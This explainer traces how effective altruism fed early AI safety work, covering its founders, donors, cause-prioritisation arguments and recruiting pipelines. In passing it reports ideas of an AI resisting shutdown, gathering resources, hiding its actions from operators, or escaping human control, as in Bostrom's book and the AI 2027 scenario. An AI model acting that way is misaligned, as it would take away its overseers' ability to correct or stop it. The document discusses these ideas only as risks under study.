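# Effective altruism and AI safety: how a movement shaped the field's early priorities, and the dispute over its influence on policy

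## What effective altruism and AI safety are, and how they met

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of organisations that use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with limited money and time. AI safety is the field concerned with preventing catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Some writers use the term to cover any harm from AI, but the narrower sense is the one with a history in EA. EA originally focused on charity for the world's poorest people, while concern about AI came from an online community and a handful of researchers in the early 2000s. From about 2012, EA groups, career advisers and donors brought many people into AI safety and paid for much of its early work. By late 2026, critics in Washington often spoke of the two as one.

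### From a drowning child to a movement

The philosophical starting point of effective altruism is an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. If you pass a drowning child and can save it, reasonable people agree that you should, even if it ruins your clothes. According to an AFP explainer that The Standard ran in October 2026, Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people with money to spare should also give up comforts to save lives in other countries. Anyone who accepts this still has to find out which charities save lives.

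Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to work on that problem. They founded GiveWell, which studies charities and recommends a few. Earlier charity ratings had relied on overheads and executive pay, whereas GiveWell looked at how much good a charity did with its money. Groups such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys cheap mosquito nets for places where malaria is common, do well on that measure. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, a conversation with the political theorist Yascha Mounk, MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, compared the approach to investing. He argued that nobody would put money into a company because a stranger in the street asked, yet people often give to charity that way.

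In November 2009 MacAskill and Toby Ord, then both young philosophers at Oxford, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to charities they consider effective. (The University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022) gives the month as December.) Singer was among the first to sign. Within a year the organisation counted 64 members and $21 million in pledged donations. Volunteers ran it until the summer of 2012.

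In February 2011, the same Oxford circle soft-launched 80,000 Hours to advise people on which jobs would do the most good. The name refers to roughly how many hours there are in a working life. One early answer was "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary.

By this time the people involved needed an umbrella charity so that they could hire staff. They also had no good word for themselves, and usually used the tongue-in-cheek "super-hardcore do-gooder", according to MacAskill (2014) in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*. In early December 2011, seventeen people voted on a name for the charity. Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin over options that included Rational Altruist Community, Evidence-based Charity Association and Big Visions Network. The founders meant it as a legal entity with no public face, and MacAskill thought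 the phrase was too abstract to catch on, but it caught on anyway. In February 2013, the blogger Jeff Kaufman added a note to his post on the rival names, *A Name for a Movement?* (2012), saying that the community seemed to have standardised on "effective altruism". Singer brought the term to a much larger audience in a TED talk that went online that May.

The name has since caused some confusion. The charity the founders registered is now called Effective Ventures, and Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) lists "Centre for Effective Altruism" as its previous name. Today's Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences and an online forum, and supports local groups, the city and university clubs that introduce people to EA. It was still a project inside Effective Ventures in early 2026, when its *Building sustainable momentum*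 (2026) set out plans for CEA to become independent that year.

Members have defined effective altruism in various ways, most carefully in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019), which splits it into an intellectual project and a practical one. The intellectual project is to work out, using evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and the practical project is to act on the findings. "Good" means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally, although MacAskill treats this as a working assumption that could change. He left out any duty to make sacrifices, partly because 80 per cent of the movement's leaders who answered a survey in 2015 did not want one in the definition.

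His definition also doesn't list any causes. Research is meant to settle whether the next dollar or hour should go to malaria, factory farming or the risk of nuclear war, and effective altruists call this comparison of whole problems cause prioritisation. The movement began with global poverty, so it could take up AI without changing its definition.

### The older worry about machines

Concern about an AI catastrophe developed separately from effective altruism. In 2000 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and is based in Berkeley, California. He has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could wipe out humanity. The rationalist community formed around his essays and, from 2009, the website LessWrong. Its members try to answer hard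 questions by weighing evidence and assigning probabilities to possible answers, and they have discussed the danger from AI since the community began.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He and his colleagues studied existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Possible examples are an engineered pandemic and a hostile superintelligence.

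So when effective altruists went looking for the world's most important problems, people in their own city had already written about this one. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more*, an article from 2022, in fact treats Bostrom's work and MIRI's early research as part of EA's parentage, alongside Singer's ethics and the fashion for evidence-based giving. That is fair as intellectual history, but it can mislead about what members cared about at first. Global health and poverty dominated the early surveys of the community, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

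The ranking shifted over the following decade, as many effective altruists came to see AI risk as an important, neglected problem on which progress was possible. Some of them also argued for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority.

### People, cities and donors in common

The name "effective altruism" has rationalist precedents too. The wiki of SL4, a forum for discussing future technology, had a page called "EffectiveAltruism" in January 2003, and Yudkowsky wrote about how to be "an effective altruist" in a 2007 blog post. One reader of MacAskill's history objected that the Oxford group could hardly claim to have invented the name independently when Ord and others there read LessWrong. Yudkowsky declined the credit, saying that he had used the phrase once and that the Oxford group had arrived at it through a more careful process.

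The personal links are easier to establish. Ord became a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute was also one of three Oxford bodies that supported Giving What We Can, with help ranging from administration to hosting events, according to REF's *Giving What We Can*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research. When CEA gathered endorsements for its short definition of effective altruism, Ord and Nate Soares of MIRI endorsed it personally. The Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with existential risk, endorsed it as a body.

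Most of this happened in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. CEA's Oxford office is in Trajan House, and an encyclopedia entry on the *Centre for Effective Altruism* lists the Centre for the Governance of AI, an AI policy research group, among the building's other tenants. In California, MIRI's staff worked near the technology companies where EA was finding recruits.

Funding also linked the two. By late 2022, Open Philanthropy had directed $260 million toward addressing risks from advanced AI. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of the grantmaker, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. MIRI also had its own wealthy backers, including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge; Vitalik Buterin of the blockchain platform Ethereum; and the Thiel Foundation.

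The communities still mix. In the autumn of 2026 Astral Codex Ten, a blog with a large rationalist readership, was helping to coordinate 79 university EA meetups in 15 countries, which it advertised as *College EA Meetups Everywhere*.

Yet many people who work on AI risk do not call themselves effective altruists. Some held their views before the movement had a name, and others came to the field later by another route. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, describes this change from inside AI safety circles, having first attended an EA conference in 2017 while she was a diplomat in West Africa. In her account, AI safety has built its own training programmes, many newcomers join because they care about AI, not EA in particular, and the field is becoming a separate movement. This is one insider's impression, and she offers no count. She adds that many of the people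 she has in mind, who work on things like computer chips and cybersecurity, would rather not be called "AI safety" either. The training programmes are examples of field-building, the term for courses, fellowships, groups, conferences and grants meant to enlarge a field.

Reputation also affects whether people identify with EA. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of EA. CEA's progress report mentions a job candidate who had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put EA on her CV. Insiders joke about "EA adjacency", which means sharing the movement's ideas and friends without accepting the label. EA has no leader or membership list, so nobody can rule on who belongs.

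AI safety is also distinct from AI ethics, which studies the harms of systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses. An AI ethics researcher might test whether a hiring tool marks down women, while a safety researcher might test whether a model conceals what it is doing from its operators. Their methods can overlap, but the two groups have tended to disagree about which harms deserve attention first. Timnit Gebru, a leader in AI ethics and founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good requires work on artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most tasks.

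### Belief, funding and acquaintance

Someone in AI who is said to have "ties to effective altruism" may believe in it, receive funding from its donors for their work, or know people in it.

Belief means that a person accepts EA's way of reasoning or reached their view of AI through it. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the EA Global conference in New York in October 2026, told AFP that the movement's turn to AI had once struck him as "a little bit off-putting" and that he had been "totally wrong about it" (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

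Funding is easier to document but harder to interpret. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave money to a Cornell University academic for research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve ends that people generally regard as good. Such a grant is evidence that the donor valued the work, but it is weak evidence about the recipient's philosophy, because researchers take money from many sources.

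The personal ties between effective altruism and AI safety include friendship, marriage and shared houses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was once Karnofsky's roommate. Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and now works at the company. Dario Amodei says he is not part of EA, while AFP describes him as a key figure in its early days. Deciding between those descriptions would take evidence about what he thought and did, which the family connection doesn't provide.

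Some people, including Karnofsky, have all three ties. For most others the record is less complete, and proof of one tie does not establish another.

### How large the movement is

There is no census of effective altruists. The best recent figures come from Angelina Li's *CEA is growing again* (2026), which counts the people who used CEA's programmes.

| Level of involvement | Examples of what counts | 2024 | 2025 |
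|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Viewing three or more pages of EA's main website; clicking a link in its newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Actively engaged | Finishing an online course; attending a regional conference | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Starting to commit | Attending an EA Global conference | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| In a high-impact role | Recent users of CEA programmes who now hold jobs that CEA rates as high-impact | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

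The first three rows should not be added together, because anyone counted at a higher level of engagement is also counted at the lower ones. The count excludes people who give through GiveWell but never use a CEA programme, and the top row includes many who only browsed a website. It seems a reasonable guess that 5,000 to 10,000 people are seriously involved with CEA's part of the movement. The 2025 rise followed two years of moderate decline.

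By mid-2026, Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* listed 11,028 people from 118 countries who had pledged to give at least a tenth of their lifetime income, up from about 7,000 in March 2022. The group's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that about 1,100 of them signed during 2025.

AI safety is only one part of effective altruism. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), told AFP in the autumn of 2026 that AI safety received the most emphasis of any cause, but that global health and development had received much more money for many years.

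### Timeline

- 2000: Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute, later MIRI.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2007: Karnofsky and Hassenfeld launch GiveWell.
- 2009: LessWrong goes online, and in November Ord and MacAskill launch Giving What We Can.
- February 2011: 80,000 Hours soft-launches. (Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism* puts its founding in October.)
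- December 2011: Seventeen people vote for the name "Centre for Effective Altruism".
- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI, and Singer's TED talk spreads the term "effective altruism".
- 2015: Elon Musk helps to create OpenAI, citing the danger of AI.
- November 2022: FTX collapses.
- April 2024: The Future of Humanity Institute closes.
- August 2025: The 10 per cent pledge passes 10,000 signatories, a milestone that Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025) celebrates.
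- November 2025: Open Philanthropy renames itself Coefficient Giving.
- September 2026: The researcher Jacob Coxon quits Anthropic with a public warning about AI companies, and days later Amodei publishes an essay calling for a slowdown.
- By November 2026: A White House memo has attacked effective altruism, and AFP reports that the movement is still growing.

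## Why effective altruists ranked AI risk among the most important problems

The case for prioritizing AI risk over malaria starts with how bad extinction would be. Most people would agree that the death of everyone on Earth would be worse than a war or a famine. Nick Bostrom argued that it would be vastly worse, because it would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born.

### The value of the far future

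*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). If people eventually settled it, and an average star supported 10¹⁰ people, it could hold 10²³ people. On this estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom's figure for minds running on computers was far larger, but he said that the exact numbers mattered less than the fact that they were huge.

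Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for hurrying, because a delay would lose far less of humanity's future than extinction would. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future could last one billion, a century's delay would lose a ten-millionth of it, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of 10 million years, which fits Bostrom's own figure of over 10 million.

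The reasoning here is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Anyone who reasons this way and wants the greatest total wellbeing should, in Bostrom's view, make reducing existential risk the top priority. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction. Bostrom's title referred to the cost of delay.)

The conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad because of what it does to actual people, and the absence of future generations is not a further loss. Extinction would then take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He put that loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, which makes extinction a very important concern but not one that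 far outweighs all the others. The loss would be greater if people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxy, but they would then also have a reason to want technology to arrive quickly.

The Singularity Institute, later MIRI, singled out AI as the danger, which Bostrom did not do in that paper. Karnofsky summarised its argument in a 2012 post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute argued that within 20 to 100 years, someone may build a machine vastly more intelligent than people. It will probably pursue some goal as far as it can, and people will not be able to stop it. The things humans value are a tiny subset of possible goals, so unless its designers take great care, the machine will pursue a goal that is disastrous for humanity.

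### Good done per extra dollar

Someone who accepts all of that might still doubt that a donation would help. Effective altruists compare problems by their scale, their solvability (also called tractability) and their neglectedness. Open Philanthropy created the framework, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours later developed a more precise version with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, mostly written in 2017, gives each factor a unit:

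- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When you multiply the three, the percentages cancel and leave good done per extra dollar.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the last factor matters. Suppose that solving either of two problems would save a million years of healthy life, so each per cent solved saves 10,000 years, and that a 1 per cent increase in either field's resources solves 0.1 per cent of its problem. One field spends $10 million a year, the other spends $1 billion, and a donor has $1 million to give. The middle column of the table shows the small field after it has grown tenfold.

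| Effect of an extra $1 million | Field spending $10 million | Same field, grown to $100 million | Field spending $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in resources | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of problem solved | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Healthy years saved | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cost per healthy year | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The donor's money does 100 times as much good in the $10 million field as in the $1 billion field, although the problems are equally bad and equally solvable. The 80,000 Hours scoring system gives the same ratio. A field with $10 million of annual spending gets 8 points for neglectedness and one with $1 billion gets 4, and every two points represent a factor of ten.

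This pattern is likely because people usually take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning each doubling of a field's resources produces about the same amount of progress. The first doubling costs $10 million in the small field and $1 billion in the large one.

Neglectedness is the awkward criterion for AI safety. If effective altruists persuade donors that the field is neglected and those donors give, the next donor has a weaker reason to follow. This growth doesn't refute the original case, and new evidence can raise the estimates of scale or solvability. But the argument from neglect needs a current spending figure, because one from 2015 will make the field look more neglected than it is.

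Narrowly defined problems also tend to score better than broad ones, and AI safety looks neglected in a way that AI research as a whole never has. Companies may do useful safety work for commercial reasons. The framework excludes this work from neglectedness and is meant to allow for it under solvability. People also sometimes neglect a problem for good reason. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health but which many scientists think is very hard to do anything about.

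Bostrom's argument enters the 80,000 Hours scoring system through the measure of scale. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point counts for as much as saving a billion years of healthy life every year, or ending extreme poverty. The organisation says that it takes a longtermist view of scale and that such exchange rates are extremely uncertain. In 2016 its scores implied that AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. That gap depends heavily on the exchange rate. *Effective Altruism*, a blog post on the framework, points out that very few people try to solve the framework's equation in practice. It adds that effective altruists still think of doing good as a maths problem, even though they usually can't put exact numbers on solvability or neglectedness.

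### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky is the best-documented case of a sceptic who changed his mind, and because he ran Open Philanthropy, the change led to grants. He first heard the argument about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. On GiveWell's blog in 2010, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he still did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

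Karnofsky set out his reasons at length in 2012. He thought the institute's plan to work out a mathematically "Friendly" goal for a superintelligent machine was itself dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 brilliant people had checked the proof before anyone switched the machine on. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed no trial run.

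Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". Google Maps is an example, because it works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An "agent" would work out the best action and then carry it out. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he saw no reason to assume that advanced AI would be an agent. Yudkowsky had written earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, but Karnofsky found this argument vague.

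Some of the complaints concerned the institute as an organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and it lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing. Karnofsky still called the reduction of extinction risks a "relatively high-potential cause" and planned to look into it further.

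In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for taking the danger seriously. He argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Such a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. Karnofsky skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying without much success. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it.

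The reaction to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did more to change Holden Karnofsky's mind about AI risk than the book's contents. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he recalled that he had always assumed experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to write down. Then Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. The published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, and no AI researcher he came across used his own distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Reports from a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, run by the Future of Life Institute, reinforced his impression, although he did not read the open letter that followed as a clear endorsement of Bostrom.

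He had technical reasons too. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances, made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. Both developments weakened his hopes for a transparent tool. He also thought MIRI had become better run.

In his published summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no academic field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. He had also become more willing to back projects that offer no quick feedback, partly because he had found more successes of that kind in the history of philanthropy than he expected.

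Karnofsky inferred much of this from experts' silence. In 2012 he took their lack of interest as a sign that they had an answer to the argument, and by 2015 he took it as a sign that most had hardly looked at it. He had decent evidence for the second interpretation. But an argument isn't correct just because researchers haven't examined it, and he acknowledged that the case was far from settled.

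By then he worried instead that whatever had convinced him had convinced everyone else, and that the field was no longer neglected. Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute money for research. Open Philanthropy surveyed the field during 2015 and decided there was still room for more funding.

Karnofsky then made the formal case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in May 2016, organised by importance, neglectedness and tractability. The case concerned "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as, roughly, AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of such AI within 20 years. He worried about misuse, for example by terrorists or authoritarian governments, and about accidents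 in which a system pursues a badly specified goal. He expected AI to be good for the world overall, and he thought regulation at that time would probably do more harm than good.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He had doubted that research in 2016 could help with machines that might be decades away and might work quite differently. A shorter forecast weakened that objection, and conversations about open technical problems convinced him that there was useful work to do whenever the machines arrived. He also argued that even if the early research came to nothing, it would help build a group of people who understood the subject.

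### Who is qualified to rank problems

Scholars of philanthropy have taken an interest in Karnofsky's claim that the field had no real experts. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) argue that when effective altruists rank problems they are also claiming expertise, because they are deciding what counts as important or neglected, a judgement that specialists used to make.

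Their clearest example comes from global health. The label "neglected tropical diseases" dates from the early 2000s and was meant to attract money from international donors for diseases such as leprosy and dengue fever, in contrast with the "big three" of HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In a 2015 report, Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, counted the big three as neglected too, because they were also short of money. This made sense for a donor looking for the best use of the next dollar, but it replaced the specialists' category with an outsider's.

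Taillandier and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy's approach to AI relied on "entrepreneurial intuition" and the size of the possible reward. That is a little unfair to Karnofsky, who gave probabilities and reasons, and whose team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers to test its plans and spoke with 25. But they are right that he made the crucial judgement himself. He decided that the existing experts lacked expertise on this question, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations, and noted that a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical had declined to talk.

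Some of the people Taillandier and colleagues interviewed shared the unease. One, who gave mainly to malaria and deworming charities, said the large expected values in longtermist arguments were "kind of like magic numbers".

### Tiny probabilities, enormous stakes

The journalist Dylan Matthews made a similar complaint in Vox after the EA Global conference of August 2015, held at Google's offices in California. AI dominated the weekend, and Bostrom gave a talk that EA Global (2015) posted as *Nick Bostrom: Astronomical stakes*. Matthews objected that if the future is big enough, any project with the slightest chance of preventing extinction will beat any project that helps the poor. He argued that nobody could tell whether a $1,000 gift to MIRI would cut the risk by a minuscule amount or a vastly smaller one, even though the choice between AI and malaria nets depended on the answer.

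Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, a term that came from MIRI's circle. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an astronomical reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, its expected value still exceeds the value of the wallet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation. In 2012, Karnofsky used the example against supporters of the Singularity Institute who told him that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, and he noted that Yudkowsky also rejected their argument.

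The usual reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. In the longer Open Philanthropy account of his reversal, Karnofsky reported that staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute generally expected to be able to argue that the scenario had at least a 1 or 10 per cent chance of happening. This answers only half of the objection. Matthews was asking how much a donation would change those odds, and even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is no reason to give to a group that can't reduce it.

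David Thorstad, a philosopher who formerly worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, has challenged the other half of the calculation, the value of reducing the risk. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he argued that people who think extinction is likely should expect less benefit from preventing it, because humanity would probably go extinct later anyway. Suppose every century of human life has the same value and carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect four more full centuries. Cutting this century's risk to 19 per cent adds a twentieth of a century, or five years, to the expected future, whereas Bostrom's figure for the same one-point cut was over 10 million years.

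In this simple model, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* times the value of one century, so even removing all of it would add just one century's value. The value is astronomical only if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Many longtermists believe this, arguing that people spread across several planets would be harder to wipe out, or that a well-designed superintelligence could guard against other threats. Thorstad thinks the drop would have to be steeper and more lasting than those arguments can support. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he also questioned whether machines that improve themselves would produce runaway growth in intelligence, partly because good ideas get harder to find.

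The value of one century is still large, since billions of people will live in it. Many people who worry about AI therefore now say they do not need longtermism. If AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive today, the expected death toll would be 80 million. Suppose, again with an invented number, that $1 billion of research cut the chance to 0.9 per cent. It would save eight million lives in expectation at $125 each, without counting anyone unborn. But if the research were a thousand times less effective, each life would cost $125,000, and mosquito nets would save more lives for the same money.

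So the short-term argument works only if the danger is fairly likely and fairly near, and if money reduces it noticeably. In 2016 Karnofsky had the impression that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, and he thought work on the problem could easily prove futile. A longtermist can support such work even if it is much less likely to help.

Concern for future generations was decisive for some people. A graduate student in computer science told Taillandier and colleagues that he had at first rejected the arguments about AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He decided to work on AI safety after thinking more about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much it matters whether future people exist.

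## How forums, career advice and local groups brought people into AI safety

People who moved into AI safety through effective altruism usually did so in stages, with help from several organisations. Catherine, for example, found 80,000 Hours while searching online before university, then read *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to the movement. At Oxford she joined the student effective altruism group, helped to run its programme and argued about AI with friends who already worried about it. Someone in the group told her to apply for a summer fellowship on AI safety, and she later did another at the Centre for the Governance of AI. As she was graduating, she applied to Open Philanthropy.

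Her story is one of eight that Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), published in 2026. Asya works on "capacity building", the organisation's term for field-building, and justifies it by arguing that a researcher who persuades one equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has almost doubled their own lifetime impact. Asya picked people who seemed to be doing valuable work, so the stories can show how the path works but not how often people who take it go on to do such work.

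### First contact

In the 2024 EA Survey, respondents most often said they had first heard of effective altruism through a personal contact (17.9 per cent), followed by 80,000 Hours (15.8 per cent) and a book, article or blog post (12.7 per cent). In the 2014 survey, 39.1 per cent had come through the online forum LessWrong, but by 2024 its share was in single digits.

These percentages depend on who answers. Nearly a fifth of the 2024 respondents reached the questionnaire through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the share who first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours falls to 11.5 per cent. The survey also covers the whole movement, including people who only give to malaria charities, so it is indirect evidence about how people came into AI safety.

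Books have long been part of the outreach. In 2015 somebody gave Marius, who later founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* during his first week at university. In a review of its work from 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported giving away 32,312 books in 2024. It also spent $4.8 million in two and a half years on social media ads and sponsoring YouTube creators. 80,000 Hours then found in an internal analysis that the ads weren't attracting promising people cheaply enough, and cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

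It put more effort into making its own videos. The first long video on its new channel, AI in Context, was about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve and escape human control. It had 5.1 million views by the time the review came out. A commenter on the team's *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* objected that the video implied most experts agreed with the scenario's main assumptions or conclusions, and cited a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of AI experts thought that existing approaches were unlikely to scale to artificial general intelligence (AGI). An expert could give that answer and still expect AGI soon by another route, but the result is a good reason not to tell millions of newcomers that the experts agree.

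### Student groups

University clubs give a newcomer something to do every week. Students run them, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) provides money and mentors. In the year to June 2025, CEA supported more than 100 university groups and 13 organisers of city or national groups, according to Effective Ventures. (Groups have also spread well beyond Britain and the United States.)

After an introductory event, the usual next step is a "fellowship", a reading group that discusses set texts, typically over eight weeks. The figures in *CEA is growing again* give a rough idea of how many people continue.

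| In 2025 | Groups in CEA's main support programme | Groups in its pilot university programme |
|---|---|---|
| Attended an introductory event | about 1,500 | 638 |
| Finished an introductory fellowship | about 700 | 235 |
| Highly engaged members | about 275 | 84 |

CEA counted everyone at each stage during one year, so some of the highly engaged members may have joined long before. If the people at each stage were the same, between 13 and 18 per cent of those who tried an event would have become highly engaged. The figures also don't show which cause anyone chose. In early 2026, CEA had only just hired someone to work out how to measure whether its programmes change people's careers.

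Some universities have AI safety groups separate from effective altruism groups, so a student can now enter the field without going through effective altruism. When Gabe arrived at Harvard as a freshman, the closest thing to an AI safety group was a weekly gathering of seven to ten people who talked about existential risk in a dining hall. He later became director of the Harvard AI Safety Team. Adam, another student, joined that team's reading group and made most of his close friends there. At a team retreat, he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. Adam now works at Redwood.

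Adam already thought superintelligence would be frightening, but he hadn't expected it in his lifetime. His new friends influenced him, but he also became more convinced of the urgency as language models improved.

### Courses and conferences

The Harvard reading group shared its name with an online course, AI Safety Fundamentals (previously AGI Safety Fundamentals), which grew into the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Participants read assigned texts and discuss them in small groups with a facilitator. The format suits people who live far from a student club or already have a job, and many take the course to find out whether the field interests them.

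Reliable figures on what participants do next are scarce. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building Analysis* reports a 37 per cent "career conversion" rate for training programmes, at a cost of $5,000 to $40,000 per career change. It is a secondary compilation, and the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many participants were already heading into the field.

Many people go to a conference next. CEA runs EA Global, where attendees hear talks and meet one to one. In 2025, CEA counted 2,943 people at EA Global conferences and 3,238 at EAGx, a series of smaller regional events, or similar events. The London conference that year drew 1,596, more than any previous EA Global. People have to apply, and CEA's bar for EA Global is roughly that an applicant is starting to act on EA ideas. Its staff encourage university groups to hold events where members fill in applications together.

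*A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) describes efforts to direct travel support to people who could not attend without it. Attendees used about 98 per cent of the support that organisers approved for London, compared with 70 to 75 per cent in the past.

Smaller workshops have sometimes had a more dramatic effect. In 2022 a student named Max went to a retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area, expecting to stay three days. Someone he met there offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He stayed six weeks, and the job turned into an internship. Asya guesses that meeting people at a similar stage makes a career change feel possible to someone who had only read about the subject online. In Asya's experience, an event doesn't have to be especially good to have that effect.

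### Career advice and the turn to AI

Many people ask 80,000 Hours for advice along the way. They apply online, and successful applicants discuss their plans on a call with an adviser, who may introduce them to people in the field. Applications rose from 909 in 2020 to 9,444 in 2024, while calls rose from 284 to 1,317. There was about one call for every seven applications in 2024, compared with one for every three in 2020. Users rated the calls 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness in 2024. The advisers planned roughly 300 calls for the first three months of 2026.

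The 80,000 Hours job board reaches more people, and it listed 5,498 vacancies in 2024. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 describes a survey of 91 employers that found about 181 placements the organisation had not known about. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, the board supplied around a fifth of the top candidates. Employers also reported more weak applicants than the year before.

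80,000 Hours has a headhunting team that sends lists of candidates directly to employers. The team ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and knew of 24 placements in which its work had made some difference. In an August 2026 job advert, 80,000 Hours (2026) said that roughly half the people hired for roles it had searched for were never in its database.

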